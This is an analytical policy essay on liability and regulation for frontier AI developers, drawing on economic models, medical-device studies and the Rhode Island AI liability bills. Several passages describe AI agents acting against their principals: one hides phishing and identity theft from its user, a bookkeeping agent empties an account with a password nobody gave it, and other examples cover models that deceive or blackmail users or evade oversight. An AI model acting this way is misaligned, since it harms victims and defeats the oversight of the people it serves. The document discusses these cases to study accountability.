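Shavell's model shows when governments should use both liability and regulation. Each company decides how much to spend on care, *x*. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as spending rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The harm an accident would do, *h*, differs from company to company. Each company knows its own *h*, while the regulator knows only how *h* varies across the industry. The socially best level of spending for each company minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm, so companies that could do more harm should spend more.

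Under liability, a company with assets *y* whose victims sue with probability *q* instead minimises *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, where *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. The company acts as if it could do less harm than it can, so it spends too little on care. But more dangerous companies still spend more than safer ones, up to the point where the harm exceeds their assets. A regulator doesn't know each company's *h*, so it has to set one standard for all. The best standard is the level of care that would suit a company of average danger. Safer companies then spend too much and more dangerous ones too little.

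When liability and regulation both apply, each company spends on safety either what the regulator requires or what liability makes worthwhile, whichever is larger. This lets the regulator lower its standard. Safer companies then stop wasting money, while the most dangerous ones spend as much as before, because the prospect of lawsuits already leads them to exceed the standard. For this reason, Shavell finds that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

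In Shavell's example, the possible harm is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. Without liability, a regulator should require each company to spend $86.12 on care. The results with liability depend on what companies own and how often victims sue.

| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better approach if used alone | Best standard when both apply | Companies the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
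| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

In the last row, liability adds nothing because it is too weak to make any company exceed the standard. If every company could pay in full and every victim sued, liability alone would give the best result, and any binding standard would make that result worse.

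Shavell assumes that courts set damages equal to the harm and that all companies have the same assets and the same chance of facing a lawsuit. The model leaves out administrative costs, so adding a second system is free. In practice, using liability and regulation together has to prevent enough harm to cover the cost of both. The model also assumes that the regulator must apply one standard to every company, which fits frontier AI poorly. There are so few developers that an agency could set terms for each one, as the Commerce Department did for Anthropic in June 2026, and regulation would then waste less than it does in the model.

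Shavell also considers a case in which part of the possible harm is $0, $10,000 or $20,000, and only the regulator knows which. Companies assume the average, $10,000. If they have $80,000 in assets and face a 90 per cent chance of a lawsuit, the best standard requires them to spend $70 on precautions when their assumption is correct and $81 when the true figure is $20,000. When the true figure is $0, the regulator should set no standard, because companies are already spending more than enough.

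This result holds only if the regulator can't simply tell companies what it knows. Shavell argues that some information is too complex or technical to pass on. That is doubtful for frontier developers, which employ plenty of specialists, but secrecy could also keep the regulator from sharing what it knows.

### When courts make mistakes

In Shavell's model, companies know what a court will do, but in practice companies subject to a negligence rule often have to guess how much care a court will call reasonable. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that this uncertainty can lead companies to take too much care or too little. Where they take too little, a regulatory minimum can correct the problem. The minimum should be lower than the level of care society ideally wants, because liability still gives companies some incentive to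 take care.

The company from the first example illustrates both mistakes. Suppose that after an accident a court would blame it 60 per cent of the time if it had taken no care, and 50 per cent of the time if it had spent the 4 on care. Its expected damages are 6 without care (10% × 60% × 100) and 2.5 with it (5% × 50% × 100). Care saves the company 3.5, less than the 4 it costs, so the company takes none. Now suppose courts always blame a careless company, but still blame a careful one half the time. The company will spend the 4. It will also pay up to 2 more for paperwork that prevents no accidents but reduces the chance of blame from 50 to 10 per cent, because that cuts its expected damages from 2.5 to 0.5.

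AI developers have little case law to tell them what reasonable care means, so they could plausibly take too much care or too little. A regulatory minimum would help most if courts also treated it as evidence of what is reasonable. This problem is specific to negligence, since under strict liability developers don't have to guess what standard of care a court will apply.

Uncertainty about how a court will rule can also deter a company from making a useful product at all. In *Litigation and Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) model this with unsafe companies, which ought to take precautions, and safe ones, which would gain nothing from them. Their three main assumptions are that companies can decide not to operate, that their products benefit society more than they benefit the companies themselves, and that both courts and regulators sometimes mistake one kind of company for the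 other. They also assume that the government can't subsidise useful products directly.

When courts make mistakes, damages high enough to make unsafe companies take precautions can keep safe companies out of the market. Suppose an unsafe company has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, which precautions costing 4 would reduce to 5 per cent. A safe company has a 4 per cent chance whatever it does, so it rightly takes no precautions. After an accident, courts wrongly clear one unsafe company in five and wrongly hold one safe company in five liable. Damages must then be at least 50 to make unsafe companies take precautions (10% × 80% × 50 = 4), and a safe company can expect to pay 0.4 (4% × 20% × 50). If its product is worth 12 to society but earns the company only 0.3, it will stay out of the market. Society then loses 8, which is the product's value of 12 minus its expected harm of 4. If courts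 misjudged two companies in five of each kind, damages would have to rise to about 67, and the safe company's expected payment would rise to just over 1.

A regulator can help by deciding in advance which companies are safe and protecting them from some or all damages, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. Companies that the regulator clears should be immune if the product does more good than harm even when an unsafe company makes it without precautions. Otherwise they should face reduced damages, which would still discourage some of the unsafe companies that the regulator cleared by mistake. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that immunity may suit vaccines and other medicines, but not aircraft maintenance.

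Developers who give away their models' weights keep little of the value they create, so Schwartzstein and Shleifer's analysis partly supports Howell's worry that liability would drive out open-source developers. But they deliberately leave out companies that can't pay damages, which is the main difficulty with catastrophic harm. They also assume that a regulator is right more often than not. Methods of evaluating models are still immature, so a regulator might struggle to tell which developers deserve protection. People also disagree about whether a frontier model does more good than harm without precautions.

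### When developers underestimate the risk

Liability makes a company respond to the damages it expects to pay, and it may underestimate them. Suppose the company in the first example believes that its chance of an accident is 6 per cent and that care would halve it. It expects care to save 3 in damages, so it doesn't take care that costs 4, even if it could pay every claim and every victim would sue.

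This possibility changed the conclusions of the best-known economic model of AI testing and liability, from *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023). The model begins with a developer who chooses how novel to make an algorithm. Greater novelty makes the algorithm more useful but its side effects on other people less certain. The developer can try it on a small group of users (beta testing) before deciding whether to release it to everyone.

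They found that requiring approval before release was not enough, because developers would still build algorithms that were too risky. Full liability gave the best possible result, but only if developers could pay for any amount of harm. When they couldn't, combining liability with mandatory testing came close to the best result, provided that testing was cheap. If a test shows that an algorithm is very harmful, the developer knows that paying damages would wipe out its earnings, even if the payment doesn't cover the whole loss. Under this combination, developers would not need the government's permission to release an algorithm.

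The 2023 model assumed that everybody agreed about the odds of harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents a new version in which developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. Liability alone then fails, because optimistic developers expect to pay less than society expects them to. A tax on expected harm, charged at release, also fails, because the regulator would have to know each developer's beliefs to set it correctly, and developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are to pay less.

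The best policy in the new model is approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release its algorithm to everyone or only to a limited number of users. It then looks at the results and either permits a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 as a voluntary trial of this kind. If developers and society have the same beliefs and nothing limits what developers can pay, liability alone is still enough.

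The two versions differ on approval partly because the developer has different choices in each. In the main 2026 model, the developer has already designed the algorithm, so the regulator only has to control its release. The 2023 objection that approval doesn't stop developers from building things that are too risky therefore doesn't apply.

The 2026 result also depends on measuring society's welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If developers are right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the policy would keep good AI models off the market and still count as a success under this measure. The policy also works best when the government can reverse a release. If a release is irreversible, as it is once a developer has published a model's weights, the policy reduces to a single decision to allow or forbid it. Small trials also reveal common faults more easily than rare misuse, since a few thousand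 ordinary customers may include nobody who wants to build a weapon.

Guerreiro and colleagues see the European Union's bans and supervised trials as close to the policy they find best, and American practice as closer to liability. The comparison fits frontier models only loosely, since EU law doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing them.

### Medical devices under lighter regulation

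Governments rarely change liability and regulation in ways that let economists separate their effects. American medical devices are an exception. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts each type of device into one of three classes. New high-risk devices in Class III generally need approval based on clinical evidence, and companies in one survey put the average cost at $75 million. Class II devices usually need only to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, at an average cost of $24 million. For most Class I devices, companies have to do little more than register the factory.

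*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied device types that the FDA moved to a lower class. It used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in patents, new products and injuries for these types with changes over the same years for similar types that kept their class. Twelve types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, moved from Class III to Class II. Another 56, including ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I in the late 1990s.

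At the time, devices in Classes II and III had considerable protection from lawsuits because the FDA had reviewed them. Moving a device to Class II preserved most of that protection, while moving one to Class I removed it. By 2015, when the FDA moved more than 200 further types to Class I, most Class II devices had already lost their protection, so the move hardly changed the makers' exposure to lawsuits.

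| Change | Exposure to lawsuits | Innovation | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to II (12 types) | Little change | Patents up about 140%; new device submissions about four times as high | No consistent change, but possibly more hospitalisations |
| Class II to I, late 1990s (56 types) | Increased | New firms filing patents up 72% | Hospitalisations 61–71% lower than otherwise expected |
| Class II to I, 2015 (over 200 types) | Little change | More new firms filing patents | No detectable change |

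Safety improved only where companies became easier to sue. Rogers also found that larger firms, which had more to lose in court, accounted for most of the improvement after the late-1990s change. The share of lawsuits against small firms that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply. Both findings fit Shavell's account of companies that can't pay damages. Prices of medical procedures that used the newly deregulated devices fell by around 30 per cent, although Rogers could measure this for only 15 of the 56 types.

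Part of the measured change in safety could come from a change in reporting, because manufacturers' injury reports entered the FDA's database in 1996, around the time of the first moves to Class I. Rogers checked reports from other sources, and serious injuries fell in those too.

The results for the 12 device types that left Class III are less reassuring than Rogers's summary that severe events did not increase. In the comparison Rogers prefers, hospitalisations rose by about three a year per type, from an average of one every four years, a statistically significant increase. The other two comparisons showed similar increases but were too imprecise to be conclusive. Some of the rise may be due to more patients using the devices. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, the Brookings economist Matthew Fiedler called these results mixed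 and somewhat noisy.

The age of a technology also mattered. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II no longer made it less safe once it had been in use for about 30 years, and that the figure for a move from Class II to Class I was 63 years. By then, companies and regulators had learned how the devices fail. A new frontier model has been on the market for months, and even its developer may not know how it fails. The devices also differ from frontier models in the harm they cause, since a faulty ventilator tube injures one patient at a time and the hospital knows who made it. Rogers says that the study concerns improvements to established devices, not radically new technology, and it covers only devices that the FDA already considered relatively low in risk.

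The study is therefore poor evidence for removing tests of dangerous capabilities from frontier models and relying on lawsuits instead. It is more useful as evidence about safe harbours. The Institute of Medicine, a scientific advisory body, had concluded that the Class II review was not enough to ensure safety, yet passing it had protected companies from lawsuits. When that protection ended, safety improved. A legislature that gave AI developers immunity for following a weak standard could therefore make the public less safe than setting no standard would. However, innovation seems to have responded more strongly in 2015, when review became lighter and companies were not newly exposed to lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument would predict this.

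Rogers could measure safety only because for decades federal law had required manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries, and the FDA had sorted the reports by type of device. American frontier AI laws require reports of only the most serious incidents, so economists can't yet make a similar comparison for the everyday harms that AI models cause.

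## Attaching responsibility to deployment and use instead of development

In Shavell's model, one company controls the danger and faces the lawsuit. With AI, the developer, the deployer and the user usually share control. A law on AI harms therefore has to specify which event triggers its duties and which of these parties is liable.

### Four possible triggers

Lawyers call the event that makes a law apply its trigger. AI laws and proposals mostly use one of four.

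| Trigger | The law applies when | Who usually answers | In the case of the bookkeeping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A company trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power | Developer | Duties begin before anyone has thought of the agent |
| Release | A developer sells access to a model or publishes its weights | Developer | Duties begin when the bookkeeping company can first obtain the model |
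| Deployment | Somebody puts a model to work in a product or service | Deployer | Duties begin when the company launches the agent |
| Particular use | Somebody uses a model for a listed purpose, or breaks the law with it | Deployer or user | Duties begin when the agent starts making payments |

A rule on use can apply before any harm, as when a bank must assess a lending tool before relying on it. It can also apply afterwards, as when prosecutors charge a fraudster who used a chatbot to write his emails.

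Lawmakers sometimes define these words differently. One bill in the Rhode Island General Assembly defined "deploy" as using a high-risk AI system to make a consequential decision, or as a substantial factor in making one. The bill's examples include decisions to provide or deny healthcare and essential government services. The company that launched the bookkeeping agent probably would not have deployed it under this definition, because paying an invoice isn't that kind of decision.

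A law triggered by a model's use, rather than its training, can still hold the developer liable. A Rhode Island bill, SB 358, would have made developers liable for harm that occurs only when somebody uses their models. But most proposals that move the trigger from training towards use also move responsibility from a handful of large developers to thousands of deployers and millions of users.

### The case for regulating use

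The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made an early case for this approach in April 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, he argued that the creator of a model, like the developer of a web browser or a calculator, can't ensure that nobody will use it to do harm. If the law made creators of such tools liable, he said, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to create them. Howard would regulate applications instead, especially in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Under his proposal, a program that recommends prison sentences would face strict rules and one that schedules meetings might face none, even if both used the same model.

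Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that governments have usually regulated how people use technology instead of how it is developed. American law placed no burdens on the protocols that carry web pages and email, but people who broke the law online were still held responsible. Similarly, if someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker instead of regulating how hammers are made. Perault wants governments to rely mostly on existing laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade practices, and to fund technical training for prosecutors. He works for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, so his employer stands to gain if AI companies face fewer rules.

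The Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews is a case where regulating use works well. According to *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, the Commission is not pursuing developers whose models can write such reviews. A model can't easily tell a real customer who wants help with a review from a spammer who asks for the same text. The spammer's review is unlawful because the spammer never bought the product, which the spammer knows but the developer doesn't.

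The comparison to a hammer is less convincing for an AI agent, which can choose its actions. Governments also regulate how companies make many products, including cars and medicines. The internet is a mixed precedent because its early protocols had lasting security weaknesses.

Perault's concern about startups had more force when legislators were using computing thresholds alone. The revenue tests in newer state laws exempt most startups from the heaviest duties. A new duty on everyone who deploys a model could apply to far more small companies. Perault largely avoids this problem by relying on laws that already apply to everyone, but other supporters of use-based regulation want new duties for deployers.

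### How rules on use can grow

Until mid-March 2025, Texas legislators seriously considered imposing extensive duties of this kind. House Bill 1709 would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that make decisions affecting people's access to jobs, loans, insurance, education and similar opportunities. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that at least a dozen states have considered bills with the same basic framework.

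The bill defined a decision as anything that could materially affect whether someone got the opportunity, or on what terms. An employer that advertised a job on social media might therefore have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad. An employer that drafted the job description with a chatbot might have needed one too. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as their example, although they also say the bill exempted small businesses that merely used AI. Their point still applies to larger employers, which would have had to rely on judges to reject such readings as absurd.

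Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the paperwork to discourage some companies from adopting AI at all, and to lead senior managers at others to take control of how employees use it. They think this would be harmful because the benefits of a general-purpose technology come mainly from many people experimenting with it.

The argument that nobody can foresee a model's uses also counts against this kind of law. A legislature that regulates particular uses in advance has to list them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that it can. Enforcing a general ban on fraud requires no such list, so the argument supports Perault's preference for existing law much better than it supports bills like the one in Texas.

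Relying on existing law has a different weakness. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to respond to each one at the taxpayer's expense, while the developer would have little or no duty to prevent the next. Ball also lists precautions for which only a developer can take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for security vulnerabilities and making a model resist attempts to bypass its safeguards. He still wants prosecutors to enforce existing law against criminals who use AI, but would add a voluntary certification scheme for developers.

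Some dangers also arise before anyone uses a model. If training has given a model a tendency to deceive people, its users generally can't detect or correct the problem, and they may be its first victims. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a rule addressed to users makes little sense for a model that might blackmail them. Deployers could discover some of these tendencies by testing their products, but a deployer such as a bookkeeping company is less likely than the developer to know what to look for.

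### Dividing development and use between governments

In the United States, whether responsibility attaches to development or to deployment and use could also determine whether the federal government or the states make the rules. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate use and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares this to American car law, in which federal rules govern how companies build cars and states govern how people drive them.

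According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would have displaced state laws such as a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. It would also have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, replacing them with national requirements for safety frameworks and audits. State attorneys general could have enforced the national rules.

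Rules on development and rules on use are hard to separate in practice. Suppose a state let hospitals use only models whose developers had tested them for errors in drug doses. This rule would cover deployment, but any developer that wanted to sell to hospitals there would have to run the test. Cato similarly expects that companies would treat one large state's rules on use as a national standard. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made the opposite objection, that the draft would turn the current minimum of protection into a maximum.

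The draft also left in place common-law remedies and laws that apply to everyone. A jury could therefore still have found a developer negligent for omitting a training precaution that the state's legislature could not have required. It is less clear whether a state statute making AI developers liable for harm done in use would have survived, because a court would have had to decide whether the statute specifically regulated development.

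Obernolte introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the earlier draft. Its sponsors want uniform national standards on transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and catastrophic risk assessment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As described, these standards would cover only part of what counts as development. The bill covers both the development and deployment of the most advanced models, so the earlier division matters less to its design.

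### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate large AI developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers, rather than use models or their uses as the main trigger for regulation. In their illustrative wording, a company would qualify if it had spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or planned to spend that much in the current one. They leave open what such a company would have to do.

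Ball and Ramakrishnan compare medicines with banking. A medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve each product. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators have to watch the bank. They think AI developers are more like banks, because developers keep changing their models and have to defend them against new attacks.

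Their objections to model-based triggers go beyond computing thresholds becoming outdated. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Models of this type also perform better when they have more computing power to answer a question after training. Even measuring the computing power used in training requires choices, such as whether to count failed attempts or the generation of artificial training data. A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous property, but developers would then have a reason not to look for one.

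Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice that an employee was sabotaging its security systems. It might also own a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some. Each could be fairly safe alone, but they could be dangerous together.

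A spending trigger can also miss some developers, since DeepSeek's cheaply trained R1 suggests that a company might build a strong model without spending anything near $1 billion in a year. The newer state laws already depend partly on a company's revenue, which can miss a well-funded developer that spends heavily before it has many customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would catch that developer. Both tests identify which companies should maintain safety procedures, but a separate liability rule is still needed to determine who should compensate the stranger whose account the bookkeeping agent emptied.

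### A model that never leaves the company

If a developer uses its most powerful model to trade on financial markets but never releases it, a law that applies on release would never cover the model. A deployment-based rule might not either, if it covers only products and services for customers. Laws on market manipulation would apply to the trading, so a rule on use can deal with this case.

Responsibility based on deployment is harder to apply when a developer uses a model internally, to design its next models or to guard its own computers. If the model has acquired aims that its developer didn't intend, it could pass them on to its successors or weaken the company's defences. At that point nobody has broken a law on fraud or discrimination, and there is no victim who could sue. A duty that starts with training, or with the size of the company, can require precautions before anything goes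 wrong. The draft Great American AI Act, which took this approach, would have required large developers to explain publicly how they managed catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model would evade their oversight.

### An agent that commits a wrong nobody asked for

Rhode Island's SB 358 was an attempt to decide who pays when an AI agent does something its user neither wanted nor expected. The law professor Gabriel Weil, who helped design the bill, gives an example in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). A user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails that trick people into revealing personal information, and to steal their identities. It hides what it is doing, so even a careful user would not find out. Under existing law, the victims would probably have to show that the developer had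 neglected a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may have been no such precaution.

The text of the House version, Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), sets out who would answer. A court would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It would ask whether the model caused the injury by conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human adult had done it. Phishing and identity theft plainly would be.
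2. It would ask whether the user intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. If so, the developer would escape strict liability under the bill, and the victim would have to pursue the user under existing law.
3. It would ask the same about any intermediary that had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on extra data), connected it to other software or otherwise modified it.
4. If neither the user nor an intermediary had intended or could have anticipated the conduct, the developer would have to pay, however careful it had been.

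Many wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer was thinking. Fraud, for example, generally requires that the person knew a statement was false and meant to deceive. Under the bill, if the judge or jury found that a human who acted as the agent did in similar circumstances would have had the required state of mind, they would presume that the agent had it too. The developer could try to prove otherwise, but not by arguing that AI systems have no mental states at all, so the court would not have to decide whether machines can think.

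The bill would have given developers two defences. A developer could show that the model had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, or that it had merely performed worse than the user expected, in a way that would not be wrongful in a human. A medical model that missed a tumour no competent doctor would have seen could fall under either defence. The bill also excluded defamation, covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and protected only people who were not using the model.

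Liability for the bookkeeping agent's theft would depend heavily on what each party could have anticipated. Using a stranger's password would be wrongful in a human, and the shopkeeper probably could not have expected the agent to do it. But the bookkeeping company had given the agent access to old emails and let it make payments without confirmation, so a court might well find that the company could have anticipated the theft. The stranger would then have only an ordinary negligence claim against the company. A court would also have to decide whether the lost money counted as an injury, since the bill covered only harm of a kind that supports a negligence claim.

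This test could have weakened the bill over time. The more often agents misbehaved, the easier it would be to argue that any user could have anticipated it, and the less often developers would pay damages. Some victims might also have had no one to hold liable. A user who knew that an agent might misbehave and took every reasonable precaution would not be negligent, but the developer would still escape strict liability because the user had anticipated the danger.

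The sponsors of Rhode Island bill S0358 presented it as a way to close a gap in the law on accidental harm (Rhode Island General Assembly, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI*, 2025). A Senate committee recommended holding the bill for further study on 18 March 2025, and it died on 20 June (BillTrack50, *RI S0358*, 2025).

In February 2026, Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues introduced a revised version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). It had no computing threshold and protected users as well as strangers. Victims would have had to sue the user or intermediary instead of the developer only if that party had intended the conduct or caused it through negligence, so the victim of a careful user could have sued the developer. However, the two defences would now have blocked every claim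 against the developer, including an ordinary negligence claim. If a developer had trained the medical model carelessly, it could have escaped liability by showing that a competent doctor would have missed the tumour too. In that respect, victims would have been worse off than under existing law. On 26 March 2026, a committee recommended holding this bill for further study as well, the last action that BillTrack50 (2026) lists.

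### Published weights that a stranger has altered

A developer that sells access to its model can watch for suspicious requests and cut off customers, but it usually loses this control once it publishes the weights. Ball points out that people who have the weights can also remove a model's safeguards, often with very little computing power. If a stranger does this and uses the altered model to steal identities, a rule on use rightly makes the stranger responsible, but the victims may be unable to trace the stranger or recover any money.

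The 2025 Rhode Island bill would have given these victims little help. It would have kept the original developer responsible for a model after minor fine-tuning, so the developer could have been liable if a well-meaning stranger had altered the model and it then caused harm nobody could have anticipated. But the developer would not have been strictly liable in this case, because the identity thief intended the harm. The victims could still have sued the developer for negligence if they could show that publishing the weights was careless.

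The bill also treated somebody who altered a model as its developer only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative of the original only if the fine-tuning cost no more than $1 million. A copy fine-tuned for $5 million could therefore meet neither test, perhaps because of a drafting mistake. The 2026 bill had no such limits and treated anyone who fine-tuned a model as a developer.

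The original developer cannot prevent this kind of misuse after release, so a rule aimed at the developer has to apply by then. Such a rule could also stop developers from publishing useful models. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the extra risk, but he thought this could change as models became more capable.

### When victims sued the suppliers of implant materials

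A developer that has to pay for what others do with its model may decide not to supply them. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes how American makers of medical implants lost suppliers for a similar reason in the 1990s. Vitek made jaw implants that each contained about five cents' worth of material from the chemical company DuPont. The implants started to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. DuPont then faced 651 lawsuits on behalf of 1,605 recipients and their spouses. It had earned a few thousand dollars from the material, and although it won every case that went to trial, this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

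DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. In one survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants had added to this fear.

Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawals with a simple model. Suppose the amounts buyers would pay for a unit of material are spread evenly between zero and $1, and the material costs nothing to make. The supplier earns most by charging 50 cents, at which half of them buy. If each unit also brings an expected legal cost of 50 cents, the most profitable price rises to 75 cents and only a quarter buy. Once the legal cost reaches $1, the supplier can't make a profit at any price and leaves the market. Leaving loses it little if most of its sales are in other industries.

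To measure the effect on innovation, Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. Their data covered 46,645 patents in 2,696 narrow technical categories. They left out jaw and breast implants to avoid mistaking the failure of those products for the effect of losing suppliers. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990. From 1990, the average implant category had 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 that Galasso and Luo would otherwise have expected, a fall of 36 per cent.

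The fall in implant patents could have other explanations, such as patients losing confidence in implants generally. Galasso and Luo therefore also compared American companies with foreign ones, which sold to the same patients but could more easily buy materials abroad. American companies' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign companies, which suggests that lost supplies were an important cause. Patents for the materials didn't fall significantly, even at DuPont. Both findings hold in the published version of the study, Galasso and Luo (2022).

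The study supports part of Howard's warning about liability for general-purpose tools. Howard expected small toolmakers to disappear, but in the implant industry the large suppliers kept innovating and their customers suffered. If AI followed the same pattern, large developers would survive while startups in medicine or finance lost access to those developers' models. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen, because harms are hard to predict and many of the companies that build on a supplier's product are small enough to go bankrupt.

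AI developers have more reason to stay in the market, however. Implants were a negligible part of the materials suppliers' business, whereas many AI developers depend on revenue from companies that build on their models. Developers might still refuse customers in a few risky fields, or demand that deployers cover their legal costs. The drop in patents also doesn't prove that the public was worse off. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but this excludes any injuries those devices would have caused.

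Lawsuits against the makers of finished products seem to do less lasting damage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Companies facing mass litigation introduced about 40 per cent fewer new products in the affected categories during the litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, and then recovered. Their patenting didn't slow, and the products they introduced afterwards had fewer and less severe safety problems. This favours placing liability on the company that designs the final product, at least where that company can pay.

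Congress responded to the implant shortage in 1998 by exempting materials suppliers from liability unless they took part in designing or producing the implants. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. A similar exemption for AI developers would keep models available to deployers, but it would leave victims with nobody to sue when a deployer went bankrupt, as Vitek had. It would also remove a reason for developers to make models safer. DuPont could do little about how Vitek designed its jaw implant, whereas an AI developer can train its model not to use passwords that nobody gave it.

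## Negligence or strict liability for AI developers

A law that holds AI developers liable for harm their models cause must specify whether victims have to prove that the developer was careless (negligence) or only that the model caused their loss (strict liability). American courts already apply negligence to any activity that puts people at foreseeable risk. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it is the only tort that clearly covers AI developers. He says most scholars who have written about AI liability want a stricter standard, but he would keep negligence and extend it.

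### The driver of the SUV

Weil illustrates the limits of negligence with the example of a man whose SUV hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether he was drunk, texting or speeding. It generally won't ask whether his trip was worth the risk to other people on the road, or whether he could have driven a lighter car. Economists class sobriety and speed as care, and how much a person drives as activity level. A strictly liable driver has a reason to consider both, because he pays for the accident even if he was careful.

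Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way. They would ask whether a company had used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a capable model at all, given how little anyone knows about making one safe. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* describes a hypothetical developer that runs all the standard tests. A criminal then gets round the model's safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam. The developer would probably escape liability, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

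Suppose a developer has run every customary test and must decide whether to release its model now or wait six months for better safety tools. Releasing now would earn it an extra $10 million but add a 2 per cent chance of an accident that costs strangers $1 billion, an expected harm of $20 million. If a court deciding negligence would look only at the tests, the developer expects to pay nothing, so it releases the model. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $20 million, so it waits.

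Ramakrishnan thinks this account makes negligence too narrow. Courts excuse a driver who takes the scenic route because society accepts that kind of risk, but no such custom excuses a company that releases a model it can't control. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug at all if it knows or should know that the drug is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers have argued instead that they took reasonable precautions.

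The drug case gives his argument limited support. Most people who use a frontier model benefit from it, so a court would rarely find one too harmful for anyone to use. A jury might well find a release negligent if the developer knew of a grave danger. A negligence claim is more likely to fail when the risk is small, the model is useful and the developer has taken as much care as its competitors.

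### Weil's three advantages

Weil argues that liability has three advantages, one of which is that it works while people disagree about the danger. To choose how strict a rule should be, a legislature has to settle roughly how dangerous frontier models are, and experts are far from agreeing. Under liability, a developer pays more if its models do more harm. But the developer still has to judge the risk itself, and Guerreiro and colleagues use their model to show that liability alone can fail if that judgment is too optimistic.

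Another advantage of strict liability is that it encourages precautions beyond accepted practice. In a 2024 letter, Anthropic suggested to California's legislators that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to the harm. Weil objects that even the best available practices may not be good enough, since Anthropic called AI safety a nascent field in the same letter. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for the harm even if it followed best practice, so it has a reason to invent better precautions or to delay a release until someone else does.

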